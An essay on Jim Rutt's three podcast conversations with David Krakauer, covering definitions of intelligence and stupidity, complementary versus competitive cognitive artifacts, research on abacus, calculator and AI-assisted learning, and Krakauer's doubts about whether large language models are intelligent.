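# Jim Rutt's conversations with David Krakauer on intelligence, complexity and AI

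## The three conversations and Krakauer's definitions of intelligence and stupidity

David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist who studies how intelligence arises in living things and in cultures. In 2015 he became president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico with no departments and no tenure. Its founders, several of them Nobel laureates, set it up in the 1980s to apply the mathematics of physics and computing to subjects such as brains and economies. Jim Rutt (1953–2026) ran the internet company Network Solutions during the dot-com boom and negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign. He came to the institute in 2002, later chaired it, and went on to host The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast of long conversations about science and society on which Krakauer was a guest three times. At the start of their first conversation (*Transcript of Episode 10*), Rutt told listeners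 that he was a part-time researcher at the institute, its past chairman and a serving trustee, and that he would probably be a little biased.

Episode 10 of The Jim Rutt Show, from September 2019, is mostly about complexity science, and in it Krakauer defines intelligence and stupidity. He returned in July 2023 for Episode 192. He and Rutt first discussed whether science is splitting into prediction by huge models and understanding by small theories, then talked about large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next) and the risks of AI. In January 2026, Rutt opened a new series with *EP 329 Worldviews*, in which he asked Krakauer about his general beliefs, from the nature of reality to why games are worth studying.

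There will be no fourth conversation, because Rutt died on 27 May 2026, as Rowson reported in *howdy on the other side*. The episode feed of The Jim Rutt Show runs to 2 June 2026 and lists no episode with David Krakauer after January. Episode 339, from April, is with John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University.

### Complicated and complex systems

Krakauer uses "complex" more narrowly than most people do. For him, a complex system is a network of parts that each learn or adapt, such as the neurons in a brain or the traders in a market. He calls systems without such parts complicated. A clock has many parts, and a list of them isn't enough to show someone how to build it, but its gears don't learn or adapt. The moon hasn't adapted either, in some four billion years of orbiting.

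Rutt offered Krakauer a rival test for complexity from Dave Snowden, who applies complexity science to business. Snowden holds that a person could in theory take apart and reassemble a complicated thing, but nobody could do that with a complex thing such as a living cell. Krakauer thought this test measured the person's skill and revealed little about the object. Many people can't reassemble a toaster, but that doesn't make it complex.

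He added a criterion of his own, the length of the theory, where "theory" means a description of the process that generates the behaviour. Newton's equations stay the same size whether they describe two bodies or a galaxy, but the theory of a complex system has to grow as the system grows, because the parts keep adapting. Chaos therefore counts as complicated rather than complex, because the meteorologist Edward Lorenz needed only three very short equations to produce chaotic motion that looks random. Gravity, the starting conditions and the distribution of mass account for most of the structure of the solar system, but Krakauer told Rutt that economists have no "social gravity" that would explain an economy in the same way.

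The criterion about length is in tension with something he said in 2023. He told The Jim Rutt Show that natural selection takes only a few sentences to state, and that it takes no more of them to account for an elephant than for a worm. He calls this "meta-Occam", after Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that prefers the simpler of two equally good explanations. His point is that in biology a simple process can produce arbitrarily elaborate things. But if the theory of the generating process is what should get longer, evolution looks about as compact as gravity. The criterion about adapting parts avoids this problem, and it is the one his account of intelligence depends on.

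### Intelligence, stupidity and ignorance

Adapting parts have problems to solve, and Krakauer defines intelligence as "making hard problems easy", which means having a mechanism or a set of rules, such as arithmetic, that leads efficiently to a correct answer. Ignorance is a lack of information, and he doesn't hold it against anyone, since more information cures it. Stupidity is following a rule that does worse than chance or never reaches the answer. He thinks it is common in investment strategies. Three years earlier, he had told the writer and podcaster Sam Harris that people pursue their stupid rules "with alacrity and enthusiasm" (*Complexity & Stupidity*, Waking Up, 2016).

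His standard example is the Rubik's cube. The cube has eight corner pieces, which can sit in 8! orders and twist in 3⁷ ways, and twelve edge pieces, which can sit in 12!/2 orders and flip in 2¹¹ ways. (The exponents are one less than the number of pieces because the other pieces determine how the last one is twisted or flipped.) Multiplied together, these come to 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, or about 43 quintillion, only one of which is the solved cube.

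| How the solver turns the cube | Moves needed from a typical scramble | Time at one move a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible solution | 20 at most | 20 seconds |
| A beginner's memorised method | roughly 100 to 200 | two or three minutes |
| Random turns | about 4 × 10¹⁹ on average | about 1.4 trillion years |
| One face, over and over | never solves it | no limit |

Random turning would eventually solve the cube, but it would take around a hundred times the age of the universe (about 13.8 billion years). Someone who turns a single face only ever sees four positions. Rutt pointed out on air that this does work if the cube happens to be one twist of that face from solved, and Krakauer agreed. The chance that a random scramble is in that state, or already solved, is about one in 11 quintillion.

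Krakauer talks as if a person could know "God's algorithm", the method that always finds the shortest solution to a Rubik's Cube. Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved in 2010 that 20 moves are always enough (counting a half turn as one move), but finding those moves generally takes a computer search, and people learn methods that take more moves. This hardly affects his point, because the difference between 20 moves and 200 is tiny compared with the cube's 43 quintillion positions.

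Since the definition depends only on a problem and a way of solving it, it applies at any scale. Krakauer's examples included how well a cell follows a chemical gradient, how well fish shoal, and how well an economy clears a market (matches supply to demand). The definition also applies to machines. In the 2026 episode he extended the idea to objects. He had been studying the Rubik's cube and the abacus, and he argued that a physical object can itself be the heuristic, the shortcut that cuts down a search. The cube's mechanism is a simple case. Turning the faces can reach only one in twelve of the ways to put the pieces together, so the solver never has to think about the rest.

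### Who chooses the problem, and what counts as chance?

Krakauer's favourite example of a stupid rule system is Roman numerals. He told Harris that western Europe kept using them for some 1,500 years, although they are terrible for calculation and India had a far better system from about the second century. He said Europeans could not multiply or divide for much of their history.

Krakauer oversimplifies the history. Adding Roman numerals is easy, because you combine the symbols and regroup them. Even his example of XII times IV is manageable, since four XIIs give four Xs and eight Is, which regroup as XLVIII. Long division is much harder, but Roman and medieval clerks calculated on counting boards and used the numerals mainly to record the results. The Indian system, with place value and a written zero, took shape some centuries later than he says and began to reach western Europe only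 in the tenth century. So Europeans spent perhaps five centuries neglecting a better system they could have learned. That is still a long time, and Krakauer is right that the persistence of bad rules is a scientific puzzle.

The example raises another problem for the definition. A clerk using Roman numerals gets the right answer much faster than by guessing, so Roman numerals are intelligent when measured against chance and look stupid only next to a better system. Krakauer seems to be using both standards without saying so. Very little is stupid compared with chance, because almost any method beats blind guessing when there are quintillions of possibilities. But comparing methods with the best known rule would make each one stupid as soon as someone invented a better one.

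Chance is also harder to define than the cube suggests. The cube has a fixed set of legal moves, so "turning at random" has a clear meaning. Writing a constitution at random could mean choosing random letters or picking at random from several competent drafts. The same constitution would score very well against the first baseline and perhaps poorly against the second.

Someone also has to say what the problem is. For a bacterium swimming towards sugar, natural selection supplies a reasonable answer, since bacteria that feed well leave more descendants. Nothing comparable settles what an economy is for. An economy that clears its markets perfectly may still leave people hungry, so whether it counts as intelligent depends on which outcome the observer chooses to measure. This would probably not surprise Krakauer, who told Rutt in 2019 that the complexity of a phenomenon depends on the observer's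 ability to theorise about it. It would be odd if intelligence didn't depend on the observer too. But the definition therefore works best for puzzles and organisms, because for societies the choice of problem settles much of the argument before anyone measures anything.

Taken literally, Krakauer's 2019 definition makes a pocket calculator extremely intelligent at arithmetic, because it depends only on how well the job is done, not on how the solver got its rules. In 2023 he told Rutt that an exam in a dark cave with only a pencil reveals more about a person's ability than an exam in a library with Google. In 2026 he said that he considers evolution integral to any conception of intelligence. Neither idea follows from defining intelligence as making hard problems easy, and both bear on his doubts about large language models.

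### The dispute over IQ

Krakauer told Rutt that equating intelligence with IQ is a case of cultural stupidity. He gave his reasons at greater length to Harris in Waking Up. He said that an IQ test is no use for an octopus, and that anyone who believes in evolution should want a concept of intelligence that covers octopuses too.

The complaint about the test's reach is fair, but Harris wanted to know whether it also held for people. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g, or general intelligence. Harris suggested that people surely differ in g, and not simply because some have learned more. Krakauer disputed this, and answered "More or less" when Harris asked whether IQ was useless even in people.

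He argued that IQ mainly measures working memory, the ability to hold things in mind while using them, and that training can extend it. People once thought the limit for remembering a string of digits was about ten or eleven, he said, but ordinary volunteers reached 300 by using clever ways of encoding the numbers. He made a similar case about Mozart, whose father drilled him in music from a very early age. Harris replied that training might sit on top of inborn differences. Krakauer agreed and said that nobody yet knows how much of the starting material everyone shares, which is a much milder position than calling IQ "more or less" useless.

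The memory experiments don't support him as well as he thinks. In the best known, in 1980, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student for more than 200 hours, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he recoded the digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. By Krakauer's definition the student had become very intelligent at remembering digits, since he had found a rule that made a hard problem easy, but his working memory seems not to have grown. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on memory training in 2016 and similarly found that people improve on the memory tasks they practise and on similar ones, with no convincing gain on tests of intelligence.

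Krakauer's own definition wouldn't eliminate g either. If someone gave a thousand people fifty different problems and scored each person by how far they beat chance, the people who did well on some problems would very probably do well on the others, and the psychologist's common factor would appear again. This pattern doesn't show that ability is innate or fixed, though Krakauer sometimes argues as though accepting the pattern meant accepting that too.

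Krakauer's claim that education makes people smarter, and doesn't just give them more facts, is better supported. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people, several of which used school-entry cut-off dates or changes in school-leaving laws. They found that each extra year of schooling raised scores on IQ and similar tests by roughly one to five points. This evidence relies on a measure that Krakauer told Harris was more or less useless.

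## Tools that teach a skill and tools that replace it

Krakauer thinks that some tools make people more intelligent and others don't. He named the two kinds in a 2016 essay for the science magazine Nautilus, and explained them at more length that year to Sam Harris on Waking Up. With a complementary cognitive artifact, such as an abacus, practised users keep the skill when they put the tool away. A competitive cognitive artifact, such as a pocket calculator, helps only while it is present, and leaves its users no better without it, or worse. Krakauer calls the first kind teachers and coaches, and the second kind serfs. He doesn't use the essay's two terms in his three conversations with Rutt, but he does discuss the idea. In 2023 he said on The Jim Rutt Show that human intelligence can "internalize the abacus", so that people no longer need the tool, even if using it is more reliable.

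Krakauer took the term "cognitive artifact" from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studies design. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives Norman's 1991 definition as a device "designed to maintain, display, or operate upon information" in order to represent something. A map fits this definition, unlike a spade. Krakauer's prime example is the astrolabe, a medieval instrument that models the sky, because it combines memory, search and calculation. He thinks phone apps offer all three.

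### Krakauer's examples and the removal test

| Tool | Kind | Krakauer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Complementary | Experts calculate on an imagined abacus |
| Map | Complementary | People can memorise it |
| Hindu-Arabic numerals | Complementary | People can multiply and divide in their heads |
| Calculator | Competitive | Users forget how to do long division |
| Satellite navigation | Competitive | It takes over from the sense of direction |
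| Car | Competitive | Drivers become unfit and depend on it |
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | Competitive | It replaces human reasoning about the game |

A removal test separates the two kinds of tool by measuring how well the user performs once the tool is gone. Whoever applies the test has to decide what to take away and what to compare the user with.

The numerals are an example of why the first decision matters. Krakauer told Harris that people who have learned them no longer need paper. That is true for 12 × 4, but very few people can work out 1,237 × 456 without a pencil, however well they know the method. Even the exam in a dark cave that Krakauer proposed to Rutt lets the candidate keep a pencil.

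Krakauer wrote in Nautilus that people who lose a competitive tool are no better than when they started. Experimenters usually set a harder standard by comparing these people with others who practised without the tool. A student who learns some algebra with a chatbot, but less than her classmates learn from a textbook, has improved by Krakauer's standard but falls short of the experimenters'.

The car doesn't really belong on the list. It does nothing with information, so it isn't a cognitive artifact by Norman's definition, and the main thing drivers lose is fitness. Krakauer's point about self-driving cars is better, since he expects them to replace route-finding as well as walking. He told Harris that he was asking whether people can count on such tools always being there, not proposing to take away anybody's phone.

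Rutt saw a tool that teaches a skill give way to one that replaces it. He was a student at MIT when Hewlett-Packard brought out the HP-35, the pocket calculator that Krakauer called the "slide rule killer". It cost about $400, and MIT barred it from tests because most students couldn't afford one. Everybody therefore still had to learn the slide rule, which Krakauer counts as a complementary tool. The ban was meant to be fair, but it also in effect made every exam a removal test, of what students could do without the calculator.

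Researchers have since run that test on calculators many times, and the results are more favorable to calculators than Krakauer's view. In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of school students. When students who had used calculators in class took tests without them, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held back their skills. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart had found much the same across 79 studies, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to weaken the average pupil's basic skills. The students in these studies were mostly learning pencil-and-paper methods too, so Krakauer may still be right about adults who haven't done long division in twenty years.

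### How an object can embody a rule of thumb

Krakauer suggested to Rutt in 2026 that an object can itself be the rule of thumb, which may partly explain why an abacus stays in the mind and a calculator doesn't. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) calls this the Principle of Materiality, the principle that a physical object turns a hard logical problem into an easy one. Its main case is the Soma cube, seven odd-shaped pieces that fit together into a larger cube. Two solid pieces can't occupy the same space, so a person holding them never has to consider arrangements in which they overlap. A computer program that represented the pieces as lists of coordinates would have to check for overlaps.

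An abacus does something similar for arithmetic. On the Japanese type, each column stands for a power of ten, which keeps the hundreds apart from the tens. A bead above the bar is worth five, and each of the four beads below it is worth one. Carrying takes a short set of bead movements. The user makes each movement by hand and sees the result, and so has something to imagine later. *Exbodiment* (Krakauer, 2024) describes the same process in chess, which people learn on a board and can eventually play blindfolded.

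But narrowing the search can't be enough to teach anyone. A calculator narrows it to one answer, and its user learns nothing about how that answer was calculated. The abacus seems to teach because it makes its user carry out the steps.

There is good evidence that experts use an imagined abacus. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which people calculated while doing something else. Speaking aloud badly disrupted the arithmetic of untrained college students but had less effect on abacus users, who had much more trouble when they had to move their hands. People seem able to picture only three or four columns at a time, though, so the imagined abacus is smaller than a real one.

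### Does the skill spread?

Krakauer's second, more ambitious claim is that learning one skill can improve others. He told Harris that no "firewall" surrounds a skill such as using the abacus, because the brain's ways of representing things are connected. Learning the abacus, he said, also improves language and geometric reasoning. By the same argument, people who give up maps lose more than skill at finding their way, since someone who can think about paths through a city can also think about paths between ideas. He also said that Albert Einstein and the architect Frank Lloyd Wright both credited their intuitions about space to the wooden cubes they played with as children. In 2019 he made a similar case for computer games on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that children who play city simulations or Minecraft develop intuitions about complex systems that school doesn't give them. Rutt agreed,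 and said that his cardboard war games had taught him at least as much as school had.

Nobody knows what Einstein would have done without the cubes, so stories about him can't settle this. At a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven, to two groups. For three years, both groups had three extra hours of lessons a week on top of their normal mathematics. One group spent them learning the abacus, and the other did more ordinary mathematics. Each year the researchers tested the children's arithmetic and place value, as well as their reasoning, mental rotation and working memory.

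The abacus group did better at arithmetic than the other children, who had spent just as long on extra mathematics. The training didn't change their basic cognitive abilities, but children who started with better spatial working memory benefited more from it. Someone who looked only at abacus experts could therefore easily conclude that the abacus had given them unusually good spatial memories, when many would have had them before they started. The abacus group started slightly ahead on two of the four mathematics tests, which the researchers allowed for by comparing how much each child improved.

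By contrast, the review *Cognitive training using the abacus* lists three studies that link abacus training to better working memory. They lasted three to five years and included 51 to 112 children, fewer than the Vadodara trial. In the study of 70 children, the trained group did not improve reliably more on the cognitive tests than the untrained group. In *Exbodiment*, where Krakauer repeats that the mental abacus helps with tasks other than arithmetic, he cites a brain-imaging study of children doing abacus calculations. Such a study can show which parts of the brain are active, but not whether the children got better at anything else.

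Even the gain in arithmetic takes time. First- and second-graders at an American school who had three abacus lessons a week for one year gained no significant advantage in calculation or cognitive abilities.

So the first claim holds up for the abacus, at least for children who get enough teaching, and the second mostly doesn't. The Vadodara children resemble the student in Ericsson's memory experiment, who became exceptionally good at remembering digits but no better than ordinary with letters. However, the trial measured what children gain from a new tool, and Krakauer worries about what adults lose when they abandon an old one. The best evidence on that loss concerns navigation. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers in virtual mazes in 2020 and found that those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. They retested only 13 of the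 drivers three years later, but among those, the heavier users had declined more steeply. Finding the way through a maze is close to the skill that satellite navigation replaces, so the result supports Krakauer about the sense of direction but is little evidence that the loss spreads to finding paths between ideas.

### Does the label belong to the tool or to its use?

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, tried to make the two definitions more exact in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In his version, a tool is complementary if people who have mastered it can do the same task about as well with a mental equivalent. It is competitive if it improves their performance while they have it but leaves them no better than before, and possibly worse, when they lose it. He suspected real tools lie on a spectrum between the two.

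Danaher also thought Krakauer had left something out. The abacus is like training wheels on a bicycle, which the rider eventually takes off. Danaher thinks much better with a notepad and pen and never expects to outgrow them, yet they don't do his thinking for him. The removal test puts the notepad in the same class as the calculator. This looks like a flaw in the test, or at least in using it to decide which tools are good for people.

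Norman would have objected to the terms "amplifying" and "replacing" because, as Danaher explains, he held that tools change the task. Someone with a to-do list has to write it, keep it somewhere and remember to look at it, which is a different job from remembering what to do. The novelist R. Scott Bakker concluded that Krakauer's distinction can't be used to decide whether a tool is worth having, since all tools involve trade-offs. Writing weakened the habit of memorising and was well worth it. A failed removal test therefore shows that a person has lost or never gained an ability, but showing that the ability was worth keeping takes a further argument.

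The most serious objection is that the same tool can teach a skill or replace it, depending on how people use it. A tourist can follow a map to the hotel and remember nothing, while a taxi driver memorises the same map. The same is true of software. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019), the researchers Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen argued that people who master Photoshop learn principles of image manipulation as well as the menus, and that designers could build AI tools that people internalise in the same way. If they are right, "complementary" describes how a person uses a tool at least as much as the tool itself.

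Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four mathematics sessions, some students practised with a plain chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints and was designed to avoid revealing answers, and some with only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with books and notes alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

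The plain chatbot therefore had much the effect Krakauer would predict, and its users didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor avoided this harm, but it was hardly a teacher in his sense, since its users did far better in practice but not measurably better in the exam. The tutor also made fewer mistakes than the plain chatbot, because teachers had supplied it with correct solutions, so the style of help was not the only difference between the two.

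Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Programmers who had the assistant do the coding averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged 65% or more. However, only a handful of programmers took each approach, and they chose it themselves, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

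A 2025 study by Benjamin Lira and colleagues found the opposite. People practised writing cover letters, some alone and some with an AI tool that would rewrite the letter for them. Those who used the tool put in less effort but afterwards wrote better letters by themselves, and they still had an advantage when tested a day later. Just seeing a letter written by the AI helped about as much as using the tool. In Krakauer's terms, my guess is that a finished letter shows most of what makes it good, whereas the answer to an equation doesn't show the method that produced it.

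Go is the hardest case for Krakauer because he chose it himself. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. That November, Krakauer told Harris that the program was opaque even to its designers and replaced human reasoning about the game. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) later examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to compare each move's effect on the player's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Human play had improved little for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves became better.

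Professionals play tournaments without a program beside them, so every game is a removal test, and they passed. Some of the improvement is probably memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves and found that play improved most early in the game, where a player can prepare, and that moves matched the program's suggestions more closely. Krakauer counts a memorised map as complementary, so a memorised opening should count too. Comparing play before and after 2016 can't rule out every other cause, though it's hard to think of one that would have arrived at the same time.

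Krakauer mistakenly treated an opaque machine as one that people couldn't learn from, though in fairness he was speaking only eight months after the match, before professionals had strong programs to train with at home. Players can study a move the program selects, play out the alternatives and work out a reason for it, even though they can't see why the program selected it. They also have a strong incentive to do so, because they will soon face an opponent without the program's help. Someone following spoken directions to the dentist has no similar need to learn the route.

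## Whether large language models are intelligent

Krakauer's doubts about large language models grew out of an older worry that science is splitting between prediction and understanding. In 2019 he told The Jim Rutt Show that, in a few narrow areas, statistical models had begun to predict better than the best theories, although nobody could follow how they did it. Some scientists would be content with prediction, while others would still want to understand the world. He expected a law "as general as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle" to keep the two goals apart. To predict what shoppers will buy, a model has to keep every detail about them, down to which toothpaste Jim likes, but an explanation of demand has to leave those details out.

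Computational chemists Rutt worked with had thought that predicting the shapes of proteins was far out of reach, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold did it with what he called "zero theoretical insight". He had also been involved with a project that built a language parser from a large number of rules, and language models far outperformed it. Krakauer replied that AlphaFold is less of a pure prediction machine than it looks, because its designers built in a lot of what scientists already knew about proteins.

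### Getting a formula out of a neural network

By 2023 Krakauer thought scientists could have both prediction and understanding. They could train a large network to make predictions. To gain understanding, they could then strip it down and search for a short formula that reproduces what is left. His example was the work of the astronomer Miles Cranmer, which he said had produced a new law for dark energy.

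It was actually dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity helps to hold galaxies together. (Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the universe expand faster.) Krakauer had this right in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (2023), which he published three months later. The data came from a computer simulation, not from telescopes. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, describe the method, which goes roughly like this:

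1. Represent each clump of dark matter, called a halo, as a point, and join it by lines to its neighbours. One small neural network computes a "message" for each line. A second one adds up the messages reaching a halo and predicts how much denser than average that spot is.
2. Train both networks together on 215,854 halos, with a penalty for every message that isn't close to zero. Each message is a list of numbers, and by the end only one number in the list carried any information.
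3. Run a genetic algorithm on each small network separately. It combines bits of algebra at random and keeps the combinations that are both short and accurate.
4. Put the formulas in place of the networks and adjust their constants to fit the data again.

Splitting the problem makes the search possible. If each of the two small networks had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both formulas at once would mean checking 10¹⁸ pairs, but searching for them separately would mean checking only two billion formulas. This is a good example of intelligence in Krakauer's sense of making a hard problem easy.

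The resulting formula adds up the masses of the neighbouring halos, giving less weight to distant ones, and adjusts for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand. Cranmer and his colleagues then repeated the exercise without the densest fifth of the halos, and tested the new network and formula on that fifth. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the halos it had learned from to 0.142 on the new ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. So the formula was both easier to understand and better at predicting unfamiliar data, the opposite of the trade-off Krakauer expected in 2019.

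Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the same method to 30 years of real data on the Sun, the planets and their larger moons in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the bodies' masses, but they had to build in Newton's second and third laws of motion. They stress that nobody can discover a theory without assuming something.

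Both successes are about gravity, Krakauer's standard example of a system that is complicated but not complex. His trade-off was a claim about complex systems, so these successes don't refute it. Rutt doubted that anyone would find something so compact inside a language model, because its parts are too interwoven. Krakauer was more hopeful. He imagined an economic theory that worked, and asked which science would do for language models what statistical mechanics did for the steam engine.

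### How much language does a child need?

On The Jim Rutt Show, Krakauer gave several reasons for thinking that language models are not truly intelligent. One was that they need far more data than people do. He said the "training set for a human" learning a language is about 1.5 megabytes, compared with hundreds of gigabytes for a large model.

The figure seems to come from Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, which estimates how much an average English-speaking adult has learned about the language, not how much language a child hears. The estimate is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of it is the meanings of words, and grammar accounts for only about 700 bits. For what a child hears, *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words by the age of 12, which would take up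 roughly 600 megabytes as plain text.

Krakauer's numbers implied that a model is trained on a few hundred thousand times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. That ratio is probably too high, but the argument still holds, because developers routinely train models on trillions of words, which is at least ten thousand times as many as a twelve-year-old has heard.

Children also seem to learn differently from language models. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) compared parent-reported vocabulary records for 1,841 children with small language models that he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. On his scale, a learner who gets the same benefit from every hour of listening scores 1. The models scored about 1, while the children averaged between 10 and 14 because they needed fewer and fewer examples to learn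 each new word. The models used a 2019 design, so the result may not hold for every kind of model.

Rutt agreed with Krakauer about the data. He estimated that he had played about 3,000 sessions of some 200 war games and could often win at a new one, whereas his evolutionary program needed millions of sessions of a single game to improve much. Krakauer took the gap as a sign that children are born with strong expectations about language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued. Rutt cited the computer scientist John Holland, who thought Chomsky had left out the constant instruction children get from parents and other children. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives some reason to look beyond grammar, because models that learned from transcripts of individual children's daily lives improved acceptably at grammar as the data grew but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world. This may be partly because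 a child who hears "dog" can usually see the dog, whereas the models had only the transcripts.

None of this settles whether the models are intelligent. The data gap means that language models learn inefficiently, but that makes them unintelligent only if efficient learning is part of intelligence, and Krakauer's 2019 definition does not include it.

### Sums and tools

Krakauer also pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was worse at arithmetic than the HP-35 pocket calculator of 1972, which had about a kilobyte of program memory. He said that such models "can't add two numbers". Rutt corrected him, saying that they handled two-digit numbers all right and started to "run out of gas" at three digits.

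Rutt and Krakauer were both too harsh about language models' arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition in which a model with 175 billion parameters got 80% right, and OpenAI had built a model of that size by 2020. The comparison with the HP-35 calculator was still fair, since nobody would keep a calculator that got one sum in five wrong. But Rutt said later in the conversation that a one-dollar calculator can outdo any human at arithmetic, and he took this as a sign of how weak human general intelligence is. Krakauer also used the calculator to argue against people who say that language models are sentient, but poor arithmetic doesn't show that they aren't, because a baby is sentient and can't add.

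Rutt responded that the model could be given a calculator. He favoured what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls "cognitive synergy", in which language models work alongside theorem provers, simulators and other programs, each doing what it is good at. Krakauer agreed that companies would do this because it is so cheap, but he objected to calling the model a general intelligence when it was handing the work to something else instead of internalising it the way people do with the abacus.

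Krakauer is right if the question is what the language model can do by itself. But he also cited Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who described the mind as a society of many simple programs. Goertzel's design is also a society of programs. If the part of a brain that does arithmetic can count towards a person's intelligence, it isn't obvious why a calculator can't count towards the intelligence of the whole system. Krakauer's best reply is that people develop that part of the brain by learning, while an engineer has to install the machine's calculator.

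### Are the models libraries?

Krakauer also complained that language models, like libraries, hold established knowledge but don't discover anything. He borrowed the library comparison from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. He said that scientists make breakthroughs by leaving the herd, and that these models are "the ultimate herd". He added that everyone he knew who had made a real breakthrough had done their best not to read the literature.

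Krakauer's theory is that discovery depends on constraint. If a time traveller had given the astronomer Tycho Brahe a powerful computer, he said, Brahe would never have hired Johannes Kepler to do his calculations, and Isaac Newton would have had no laws of planetary motion to simplify into the law of gravity. He made a similar claim about Dmitri Mendeleev, who might not have found such a neat periodic table if he had known about protons and electrons, though Rutt called that claim a conjecture. Krakauer therefore proposed to "hobble" large language models by shrinking them until they get smart, which he compared to putting them in a dark cave with a pencil.

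The story about Brahe leaves out the importance of his precise data. Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best attempt at one for Mars missed Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. With poorer data he might never have noticed. Lemos and his colleagues came close to running the experiment that Krakauer imagined. They had a powerful computer and decades of precise data, and they still recovered Newton's law, because they told the computer to prefer short formulas. Krakauer is therefore right that a constraint helps, but scientists can choose to impose one even when they have plenty of data and computing power.

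Rutt thought the library was a very bad metaphor for large language models because "they lie all the time". He found them much better as quick analysts. In ChatGPT's first week, he had it compare *Moby-Dick* with *Lord Jim*, and he thought the essay would have earned an A minus from his high-school English teacher. He also asked for a table comparing Marxism, capitalism and Game B, a social movement he had worked on for ten years, and let the model choose the categories. He judged the result at least as good as a sociology postdoc's. It took 90 seconds and cost less than two cents.

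Rutt's best evidence was a program he was writing to help people develop film scripts. It could call a language model a hundred times per draft, and it brought in the writer at the right moments. A first draft took about 20 hours of human work, compared with about 1,000 for a writer alone. People in Hollywood had told him that the result was as good as a paid screenwriter's first draft. He concluded that the models were more creative than most people are nearly all of the time. He also thought that anyone who refused to use them would fall behind, like a scientist who still had to drive to Albuquerque to look up a paper.

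Rutt was judging his own product, and in 20 hours he could have supplied many of the good ideas himself. But he was answering the right question. Krakauer had compared the models with the few people who make breakthroughs, and nearly everyone would count as a library by that standard. Rutt also limited his claim. He said that a language model wouldn't do what Albert Einstein did, because it has no geometry and only "language correlation", although one that worked with a physics simulator might. And he was sure that the models weren't sentient, because information passes through them in one direction and they can't change themselves.

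### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer restated his case more carefully in 2025, with the neurologist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. They start with "emergence", a word AI researchers often use when a model suddenly gets good at something as it grows. In the addition test, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They say a jump like this isn't enough to show emergence, because a computer program can also start working all at once when somebody adds the last missing piece. They want evidence that the network has formed a new and simpler internal description of its problem, as physicists do when they describe a fluid by its pressure instead of tracking every molecule.

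Krakauer and his co-authors think there may be a few such cases. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal picture of the board. Others have since argued that the picture is really a large "bag of heuristics", so Krakauer and his co-authors leave the question open.

Even a genuine case would show only an emergent capability. They reserve "intelligence" for solving many kinds of problem quickly and with little energy, using ideas that can be adapted to new problems. Physicists did this when they carried the inverse-square law over from gravity to electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't draw an analogy between them, so it is capable without being intelligent. They suspect that language models do "more with more", whereas a mathematician can do "more with less".

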